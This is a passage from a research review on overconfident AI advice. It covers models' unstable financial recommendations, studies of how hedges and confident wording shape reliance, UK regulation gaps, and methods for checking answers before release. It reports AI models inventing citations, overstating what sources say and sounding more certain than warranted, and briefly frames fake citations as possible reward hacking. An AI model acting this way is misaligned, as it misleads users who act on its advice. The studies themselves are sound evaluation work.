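| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5 | 15.3 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4.2 | 16.3 | 34.3 |

Some people had good reasons to change their answer, since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews. But the researchers found similar swings, of 11 to 18 points, among 171 people who had twice rated their willingness to take risks in a calmer period, mostly six months apart. The swings in the main test were largest for people under 40, averaging 20 points compared with 10 for people aged 60 and over.

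How far the advice should move depends on how much of the change in an answer is noise. Bakshi and colleagues used a standard formula from the theory of psychological tests, which treats an answer as a true attitude plus random error:

estimated attitude = expected answer + λ × (given answer − expected answer)

The expected answer is the one predicted from the client's age, income and other facts, and λ is the weight to give the client's actual answer. The correlation between people's two answers was 0.47, and the other facts explained 21% of the variation in answers, so λ is (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or about 0.33. A one-level change in a person's answer should therefore change the estimate of their attitude by only a third of a level.

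By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as it should have. This estimate is less certain than the measured swings because it depends on two assumptions. The first is that every change of mind is noise, and the second is that a model told an answer is very reliable gives the same advice it would give if it knew the person's attitude perfectly. If the answers were much more reliable than these surveys suggest, with a correlation of 0.8, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be roughly in line with the standard and the other models would overshoot it by 30% to 50%. Bakshi and colleagues do not claim that models give worse advice than human advisers. Any adviser who based a portfolio directly on one unreliable answer would have the same problem.

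### What a portfolio percentage implies

In the audit, GPT-6.1 Sol's recommended stock allocation moved by an average of 26.7 percentage points for each level of the risk question. Suppose it recommends holding 60% in stocks to a client who chose one of the two middle statements about risk. If the client had chosen the next statement up or down, the recommendation would have been roughly 87% or 33%. The recommendation depends on an answer that many people change when asked again, but the client can't tell this from the 60% figure, which looks like the result of a measurement.

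Repeating the prompt would not reveal the problem, because GPT-6.1 Sol's advice moved by only one point when the researchers did so. A method that measures confidence by agreement among repeated answers would therefore rate the model as highly confident. But giving about the same percentage for the same profile each time is no evidence that the profile describes the client well.

Rounding a percentage doesn't show how uncertain it is. A client may take "60%" as approximate without knowing whether it means 58% to 62% or 33% to 87%. In Ross and Lo's study, 89% to 100% of the percentages that models gave without web search were multiples of five. When the researchers required a web search, that share fell to between 63% and 69% for the GPT-5.4 models. Their figures then looked more exact, although the search had supplied information only about markets and interest rates, not about the client.

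A warranted recommendation would give a range and explain what would move the client within it, or ask a question first. Bakshi and colleagues tested asking a question with 200 of the households. In one scenario, the client's answer differed by one level from their previous one, and the client said it was a mistake when asked. Asking the question reduced the average change in the advice from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the advice still responded fully when a client confirmed a real change. This was a best case, because the researchers supplied the question and wrote clear replies to it.

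Simply warning the models that clients' answers about risk are unreliable worked less well. It roughly halved the unwanted movement but also halved the response to real changes. In a related test, the warning raised the average recommended stock allocation for clients who had refused all financial risk from 4% to 22%. A model warned about unreliable answers can therefore still give unsuitable advice, in this case by overriding what a cautious client said.

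The audit's models returned only a percentage, so the audit does not show whether they would have qualified the figure in an ordinary reply. Ross and Lo collected written explanations, but their AI judges rated qualities such as specificity and depth, not how certain the text sounded.

### Models' estimates of their own performance

As part of a wider study of biases in economic and financial decisions, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models overestimate their own test performance, as people often do. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, they adapted a procedure that psychologists had used to measure this in people. Of the four large models they treated as their main examples, Llama 3 70B overestimated its performance in all 100 runs, while GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in none.

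This is mildly good news, but the models date from 2023 and 2024, and an accurate estimate of a total score does not identify the wrong answers. On a set of general knowledge questions, GPT-4 was too sure that its estimates were close to the truth (overprecision) in 49% of runs.

Role instructions can also raise a model's stated confidence. Bini and colleagues told twelve models to think of themselves as rational investors. On questions about preferences, such as choosing between a gamble and a certain payment, the share of answers with a stated confidence above 0.9 rose by 6.6 percentage points, and the share that met the economists' definition of rational rose by 4.3 points. Telling a model to act as an experienced adviser may therefore make it state more confidence too, though this experiment did not test that instruction.

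### Fraud warnings and financial misconceptions

*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) found that models were better than human participants at detecting fraud and at resisting pressure from investors who wanted to go ahead. The 1,201 human participants were not especially naive, since 77.5% scored at least 4 out of 5 on a financial literacy test. Certainty is warranted and useful when a model warns someone about a fraudulent scheme.

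Models can also weaken mistaken beliefs about money. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) had participants discuss their most strongly held financial misconception with a model that tried to correct it. Their agreement with the misconception, on a scale from −100 to 100, fell by about 30 points more than their agreement with a neutral statement they had also discussed. The effect was still present ten days later. Participants moved towards neutrality rather than actively rejecting the misconception.

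In a second experiment, the effect depended on the model's instructions. When the researchers told the model to correct the misconception, agreement with it fell by 49 points relative to a group that did an unrelated task. When they told the model only to discuss the belief, average agreement hardly changed, but 27.6% of people moved at least five points further towards the misconception, compared with 10.8% of those who did the unrelated task.

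One likely reason is that the model did not reliably identify the misconceptions. Ross and colleagues asked GPT-4o five times how far it agreed with each of ten common misconceptions, and its average response to several of them was agreement. In the successful condition, the researchers had already identified the wrong belief, whereas a public chat service has to do so unaided. ChatGPT and Copilot failed to do this with the ISA allowance. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models may be more consistent.

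### No regulatory protection for users of general chatbots

In the UK, a client who gets unsuitable advice from a regulated adviser can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. A user who gets the same portfolio recommendation from a chatbot, in the same professional tone, has no such protection. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, according to its *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. A tool built to give financial advice would probably fall under its rules.

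Many users overestimate how well they are protected when AI gives them financial information. In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. It found that 44% wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation if it went wrong. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, a survey of 5,026 people in April, asked what someone could do if investment advice from a general chatbot turned out badly. Only 40% knew that there was no formal route to redress. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 41% chose at least one route that does not exist.

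AI could also help people who currently go without financial advice, according to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) explains that the review did not recommend immediately extending regulation to general chatbots. The review instead asked the FCA to study their effects within three to six months, including whether the boundary between regulated advice and general guidance still works.

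In October 2026 the FCA urged AI providers to make the limits of chatbots' financial guidance clearer, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The same month, its head of consumer investments said the regulator would not push for new AI legislation, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). For now, a saver who loses money by following a general chatbot's advice is unlikely to get any of it back through the UK's financial complaints system.

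## How readers respond to confident wording

Overconfident advice does the most harm when its tone leads people to act on it. To test whether it does, researchers have to give people the same answer in different wordings and record what they do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice about how to behave. Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, is a separate skill. A person can come to trust a chatbot less without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

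### What models know and what people think they know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether readers can tell from a model's explanation if its answer is right. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers that GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 gave to multiple-choice exam questions, or that a version of GPT-4o gave to trivia questions. They estimated the probability that each answer was right, and the researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities.

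The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The readers' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The ordinary explanations therefore gave readers little of the reliability information in the token probabilities.

In the second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' estimates rose with each step up in certainty and with the length of the explanation, even though the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. Readers were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw a long explanation (0.54) than when they saw only the answer and the statement of certainty (0.57). A page of tax reasoning may therefore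 convince a reader more than a single line, even if both are based on the same guess.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence, using only the ratings from the second experiment where the two already matched. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation from existing ratings, and nobody had used such a system.

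The matched wording also did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if the reader has no way to find a better one. Across those experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time.

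A larger experiment found a much smaller effect of expressed confidence. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Most screenshots indicated high or low confidence through a label, a percentage or a phrase such as "widely accepted".

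On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 on average, and those marked as low-confidence at 3.62. The gap between correct answers (3.77) and wrong ones (3.62) was almost the same, so the confidence marking affected ratings about as much as correctness did. High-confidence marking raised ratings of both correct and wrong answers. The effect may have been smaller than in the earlier study partly because each person saw only one answer and couldn't compare it with others.

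When people learned that an answer was wrong, they also lost more trust in the chatbot if it had sounded confident. However, they were rating their impressions of a stranger's conversation, and none of them had to decide whether to take the drug.

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, who disagreed about what a chatbot's confidence means. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. She might therefore miss a mistake that she would have caught by checking.

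### "I'm not sure, but"

Wording also affects whether people rely on an answer. Zhou and colleagues found that people never relied on answers that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", but relied on 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Milder phrases had less effect, and people still relied on 84% of answers that began "It's most likely".

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how 404 people responded to hedges in medical answers. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions and could follow links or search the web. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI system, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, worded either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers assigned the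 hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the system by about 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by about 9. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which were not statistically significant. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, though their ratings of its trustworthiness hardly changed.

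The group without AI answers did best because the system was wrong so often. On the questions it got wrong, people who saw its unhedged answers were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people who saw no AI answers.

A follow-up, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), did not find the same gain in accuracy. It gave 192 people similar questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, again half of them wrong. Instead of hedges, one group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw one for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw one for each word. Accuracy was 65.7% without scores and 61.7% to 64.8% with them, and the differences were not significant.

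The scores changed people's behaviour, but not always for the better. Scores for individual words raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. Scores for reasoning steps made people less confident in their own answers, but also less likely to check. They clicked on a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without scores. GPT-4o mini produced the scores itself, and Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores failed to improve accuracy partly because models are often overconfident. The study therefore does not directly test whether well-placed hedges work.

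People may also follow AI advice simply because it gives them an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer. With AI advice, they almost never declined, although the advice was usually wrong. They gave more wrong answers and felt more confident. Paying people for accuracy helped, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. The experiments compared advice with no advice, so they do not show how much the tone contributed.

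### Why the placement of hedges matters

A hedge improves discrimination only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and readers follow 90% of the answers without a hedge and 50% of those with one. The table compares three ways of placing the hedges:

| Answers with a hedge | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Share of followed answers that are right |
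|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| All 100 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 15 of the 20 wrong and 10 of the 80 right | 68 | 12 | 85% |

Hedging every answer stops readers from following 8 wrong answers, but also 32 right ones. Of the answers readers still follow, 80% are right, as before, because readers can't tell from the hedges which answers to doubt. A disclaimer on every reply, which a later section covers, has the same problem.

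With the targeted hedges, readers follow 6 fewer wrong answers and 4 fewer right ones. If readers reacted more strongly to hedges, both numbers would grow in the same proportion, so only placing the hedges better can improve the trade-off.

In this example, hedging every answer still makes sense if following a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as ignoring a right one. That might be true of a question about a potentially fatal dose, but probably not of a routine question about a tax form.

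In the study by Kim and colleagues, accuracy rose even though the hedges were random. This seems to contradict this argument, but accuracy probably rose because participants could check the answers. In the group with first-person hedges, people reported using their own web search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. A reader who checks can keep the right answers and discard the wrong ones, even if the hedge doesn't distinguish between them.

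The system's low accuracy also made checking its answers unusually worthwhile. Within the same group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the system was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the system was wrong, which is a net gain when right and wrong answers are equally common. If the system had been right 80% of the time and people had reacted the same way, random hedges would have lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points and impersonal hedges by about 6.3 points.

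This calculation is rough because it uses an exploratory analysis and leaves out any effect on answers without hedges. Seeing some hedged answers may have made people more careful with the rest. When the system was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that saw no hedges.

The most direct test of placement used a puzzle instead of advice. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 people read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place. They judged whether the AI had chosen correctly and said what they would do next. When they saw only the AI's usual messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and did no better than chance at telling right moves from wrong ones.

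The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to each message, and a hedge to the wrong moves. People now accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. But the researchers also tried placing the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which identified wrong moves only slightly better than chance. People deferred to these hedges but did not make better decisions.

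Poelitz and colleagues could place the hedges accurately because they already knew which moves were wrong. A company that runs a chatbot doesn't know which answers are wrong when a user asks about a deadline or a dose. Its hedges can improve users' decisions only to the extent that it can predict the model's mistakes or persuade users to check the answers.

### Trust in medical and legal advice

Several studies have found that people trust models' advice as much as advice from professionals, or more, but these studies did not vary the wording. In Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 300 people took part in three experiments with answers from GPT-3 and from doctors on HealthTap, an online health service. Four doctors had rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. In the second experiment, 96 people rated answers without knowing who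 had written them:

| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, so many participants missed the problems. The differences in willingness to follow the advice were not significant. Participants were also only imagining themselves as patients, so their stated willingness is weaker evidence than actual behavior would be.

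"Low accuracy" covered answers that most of the doctors had rated only "maybe" accurate, as well as worse ones. The doctors also knew that a model had written the answers. In a further test, doctors rated GPT-3's answers as less accurate than other doctors' answers when they knew the source, but the ratings did not differ significantly when they did not know it. Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been better than the label suggests.

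A confident tone does not obviously explain participants' trust in GPT-3. In one example, the doctor's answer was more definite than the model's. Asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, the doctor began with "No" and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". Participants also found GPT-3's answers easier to understand on average, which may have mattered more than their tone.

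In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran experiments on legal advice with 288 people in the UK. Participants read advice from GPT-4o or a lawyer on traffic, planning and property problems, and rated how confident they would feel acting on it, from 1 to 9. When they did not know the source, they rated GPT-4o's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. The gap was smaller in a second experiment, 7.08 to 6.82. When participants knew the source, the difference was not significant.

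Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was accurate, so readers who preferred the model's answers weren't necessarily mistaken. They suggest that models' fluent, decisive style may be persuasive, but their examples are mixed. On a garden fence dispute, the lawyer wrote "You do not need to obtain planning permission" and gave the conditions, while GPT-4o advised complying with the council. GPT-4o's answers were also shorter on average and used more complex language, either of which could have affected the ratings.

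A large difference in trust doesn't always change what people do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to charity. Some of the 572 participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant acting as an adviser, and some received no advice. People rated ChatGPT 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and the differences were not significant.

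One reason may be that ChatGPT and the human advisers gave such similar advice. When they suggested an amount, ChatGPT's average was £36.70 and the human advisers' was £35.90, so people who trusted ChatGPT more had little reason to choose differently. The result does not rule out a larger effect on questions where a confident model and a cautious person would recommend different things.

Neither the experiment by Bean and colleagues nor the student survey by John and colleagues tested the effect of wording. The best evidence that wording itself affects decisions therefore comes from studies of short factual questions, not long conversations about a user's own problem.

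### Comparing models with professionals

Lawyers, doctors and financial advisers can also sound too sure, which is a reasonable reply to criticism of chatbots. People, like models, show the hard-easy effect, meaning they tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Schneiders and colleagues argue that lawyers tend to hedge, because a mistake could damage their reputation or lead to a negligence claim or the loss of their licence. But they infer this from lawyers' incentives, and their experiments did not measure how often lawyers are wrong when they sound certain.

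A fair comparison would ask models and professionals the same questions, including some that omit a decisive fact, and let both ask for more information. It would also let the professionals work as they normally do. Schneiders and colleagues had unpaid lawyers write short summaries, although lawyers rarely advise clients in a single paragraph. Shekar and colleagues used brief forum replies, some with spelling mistakes, from doctors who could not examine the patient.

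Experts would then need to grade the answers without knowing who wrote them, since knowing the source changed doctors' ratings of GPT-3. Researchers could rate how confidently each answer is worded, using one scale for all of them, and compare the ratings with the answers' accuracy. This would show whether models or professionals are more overconfident, and whether either group hedges more when it is wrong.

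Measuring the effect on clients would need a separate experiment with real decisions. Maier and colleagues' design is a useful start because people talked to a live adviser and could lose money on their choices. But the human advisers were ordinary participants, and only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human. A better version would use qualified advisers and questions with known answers, and vary the wording of the advice separately from its source.

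The study would also need a group without professional advice, because many people who ask a chatbot may otherwise have only a search engine. A model could be more overconfident than a good lawyer and still leave them better off, or it could do worse than the search engine, as one did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

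## Detecting unwarranted certainty before it reaches the user

Readers often can't tell from an answer's wording whether to trust it, so a deployer may want to check answers before showing them. In a full check, software splits the answer into claims, picks out the ones that matter, looks up the sources they cite, tests whether each source supports its claim, and estimates how confident the model is. It then releases the answer, revises it or sends it to a person.

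| Step | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims | Nothing by itself | Facts and exceptions the answer leaves out |
| Pick the claims that matter | Nothing by itself | Important claims mistaken for background |
| Look up each source | Invented cases, studies and web pages | Real sources that don't support the claim |
| Compare the source with the claim | Misattributed citations and overstated claims | Rules that don't fit the user's case, and outdated sources |
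| Estimate confidence | Guesses that vary between attempts | Errors the model repeats every time |
| Release, revise or send to a person | Errors that only someone who knows the case can see | Whatever the reviewer has no time to read |

Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately. Most tests check for wrong or unsupported claims without scoring how certain the wording sounds.

### Splitting an answer into claims

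The model told the user who lost a case against the Department of Veterans Affairs that there are 30 days to appeal, citing Rule 4(a)(1)(A). The checking software, usually another language model, has to extract the claim that this user's deadline is 30 days. If it extracts only the claim that the rule sets a 30-day limit, that claim will pass every later check, because the rule does set that limit in ordinary cases.

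The software can also miss claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 14 models back up clinical answers with quotations. Software split each answer into sentences, and a model kept those with at least one checkable clinical claim. This filter kept only 345 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 792 sentences, partly because Haiku often put quotations directly into its answers, which left little that the filter recognised as a claim.

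That filter treats a drug dose and a background fact the same way. Taranukhin and Shwartz's test is whether the truth of a claim would plausibly change what the user does. With it, a deployer could put more effort into checking the dose. But neither approach detects what an answer leaves out, such as a question about where the tenant's flat is.

### Looking up the source

Citation lookup is the cheapest check and, within its limits, the most reliable. CourtListener's free Citation Lookup takes a user to the cited case, and a version for developers checks every citation in a brief and flags those it can't find. Hicks notes that the tool doesn't check whether a case supports the point it's cited for, which "still takes a careful read".

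Checking only whether a cited rule exists may catch very few bad citations. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations of legal rules by 15 models. Only 53.2% were correct. Another 45.2% pointed to a real rule that did not support the claim, and 1.6% to a rule that did not exist. Even a perfect existence check would therefore have caught only about one in 30 of the bad citations. Accuracy ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for a mid-sized Nemotron model.

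Lookup also produces false alarms, because no database is complete. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. A checker built on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, while one built on GPT-5 flagged 25.0% because it more often searched elsewhere first. The same problem affects citations outside law. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automatic verification matched human labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because it could not distinguish nonexistent works from those missing from its databases.

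### Testing whether the source supports the claim

Once the software has the source, it can use a model to check whether the text supports the claim. Demir and Canbaz (2026) built a test of this step in *When Citations Mislead?*, using 85 decisions of New York's highest court. The test has 3,396 short claims of the kind lawyers put in brackets after a citation. The cited decision supports a quarter of the claims, contradicts half, and doesn't address the rest. Seven models read the full decision and sorted each claim into one of those three groups.

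The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, and all but one scored at least 90%. For a deployer, though, the important figure is how often a model approves a claim it should have rejected:

| Model | Approved claims the decision contradicts | Approved claims the decision doesn't address |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.4% | 8.3% |
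| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Models detect claims that contradict a source more easily than claims that add something the source doesn't mention. They did worst on claims that added a plausible precedent the court had never mentioned, with an average accuracy of 72%. The models' own knowledge of law also interfered with their judgments. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the section number of the traffic law, but models that could identify what the section covers often marked the claim as supported. This is defensible because the description is accurate, but the same habit would be dangerous when a model's knowledge of the law is out of date.

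These scores are probably close to a best case. The researchers had a model write the claims, apparently Gemini 3 Flash, which then scored highest. They also supplied the right decision each time, whereas a real checker has to find it.

Liu and colleagues tested the harder task on 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and 300 model-written summaries of what cases had decided. They put errors into half of the excerpts. The checkers could search legal databases and the web. On the 390 items held back for testing, the GPT-5 checker found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were right. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were right. At these rates, GPT-5 would raise roughly 120 false alarms for every 100 errors in the documents, and Claude Code about 20. In ordinary documents, where fewer citations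 are wrong, a larger share of the flags would be false.

GPT-5 caught 83.2% of misrepresented holdings but only 52.8% of wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. It missed some other errors because it ran out of its 30 permitted steps, which happened in 29.5% of the excerpts, often after it had repeated failed searches. The checkers also found more than ten citation errors that the briefs' human authors had made.

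Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes an open-source program that extracts case citations from a document, then checks whether each one is real and supports the text. The team tried it on 26 court filings that contained false citations. It takes about eight minutes per document. The announcement gives no detection rate.

### Clinical claims with quotations

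A deployer can make checking easier by requiring the model to quote its evidence. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, together with the relevant sections of four American clinical guidelines. The models had to follow each claim with an exact quotation. Ordinary software checked whether the quotation appeared in the guideline, and then the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether it supported every part of the claim. The table shows the results for five models, as shares of all their claims. The last column adds claims for which a further search of the same sections found the missing evidence.

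| Model | Exact quotation attached | Quotation fully supports the claim | Supported after further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately but made claims that went beyond its quotations. In one answer, it wrote that a patient should hear about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation beside this sentence supported the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but did not mention when to start. A busy doctor could easily assume that it covered the timing too.

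A filter that released only claims fully supported by their quotations would have held back 63% of Opus 5's claims, even though the model had read sections containing the evidence for about three-quarters of the claims held back. Such a filter is therefore better used to send an answer back for more quotations than to block it. Telling the models to support every point of a claim helped most of them but did not fully solve the problem.

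The study also measured a fault close to unwarranted certainty, in which a claim makes a recommendation sound stronger than it does in the quotation, such as by changing "should" to "must". The judge found this in 293 of the 7,049 claims that had an exact quotation, or about 4%. Added details were a much more common fault.

The judge seems dependable, since its verdicts closely matched those of two human annotators on 70 sample cases, though both annotators helped write the paper. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a verifiable claim is not necessarily correct. The guideline may be out of date, and a claim with a poor quotation may still be true.

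### How model judges go wrong

Whether a source is still current is a separate question, and a judge may answer it badly if its records have gaps. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this on internet technical standards, because their publisher keeps a full index of which document replaced which. Four models judged answers that cited a replaced standard. They always saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents. In some runs they also saw a line from a replacement record, from which the researchers had deleted half the entries. For 24 replaced standards the record therefore wrongly listed the old document as in force:

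| Judge | Errors caught without the record | Errors caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The judges could mostly work out the answer from the documents, but they relied on the record even when it lacked the relevant entry. When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma caught most of the errors it had missed because of the record. The warning also brought back false alarms about older standards that a newer one had amended but not replaced. When the record was correct, the judges caught nearly every error, but a simple lookup would have done the same. Nobody has shown that the same problem occurs with court decisions, but it is a reasonable worry because any list of overruled cases will lag behind the courts.

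Model judges are even less reliable without access to the real sources. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), model judges rated how verifiable clinical texts were. Without information about the actual references, their agreement with one another was slightly below chance (−0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). They were rating whether a text looked well referenced, which is the mistake a trusting reader makes. When they had that information, agreement rose to 0.89.

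Researchers disagree about whether several model judges are better than one. Demir and Canbaz think a vote could help, because only eight of their 3,396 claims fooled all seven models. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) objects that a jury of judges with different standards still cannot establish which standard is right. The objection seems correct about measuring an error rate, which needs some human-labelled answers, but it doesn't rule out using disagreement between models as a reason to check a claim again.

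### Token probabilities as a filter

When an answer cites nothing, or its sources are inconclusive, a deployer can still estimate the model's confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to do this on 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams. Nine models, all now old, picked an answer to each question and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. These ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs between about 0.5, which is chance, and 0.7. The probability the model gave to the token for the letter of its chosen answer did better for every model, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.87.

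GPT-4o gave the best result. Its answers were right 98% of the time above the best cut-off and 66% of the time below it. The reported rates imply that a deployer using that cut-off would have sent about 28% of all answers for review and still released 13% of the wrong ones. The cut-off rounds to 100%, and the researchers chose it using the same questions they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones.

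The result may not apply to advice in ordinary prose, where no single token expresses the decision. The researchers also had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their interfaces did not provide these probabilities at the time.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy refines the measure of agreement among repeated answers described earlier. It uses the shares of all the groups of answers, not only the largest. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, made the method widely known. It works as follows:

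1. The system collects several answers to the same question, typically ten.
2. It puts two answers into the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together.
3. The system works out the share of answers in each group, p₁, p₂ and so on.
4. It combines the shares into one score and treats answers with a high score as doubtful.

semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ × log pₖ

Suppose seven of ten replies about a filing deadline give 30 days, two give 60 and one gives 14. With natural logarithms, the entropy score is −(0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.2 × log 0.2 + 0.1 × log 0.1), or about 0.80. The score would be 0 if all ten replies agreed and about 2.30 if they all differed.

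Semantic entropy targets arbitrary errors. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib acts on, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version that used only wording. The method can group replies too strictly. When some replies dated a television launch to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, it put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

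Longer answers have to be split into separate claims before they can be checked. The researchers had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the system measured how closely the new answers agreed with the original claim. A page of tax advice with a dozen claims would need dozens of extra calls to the model.

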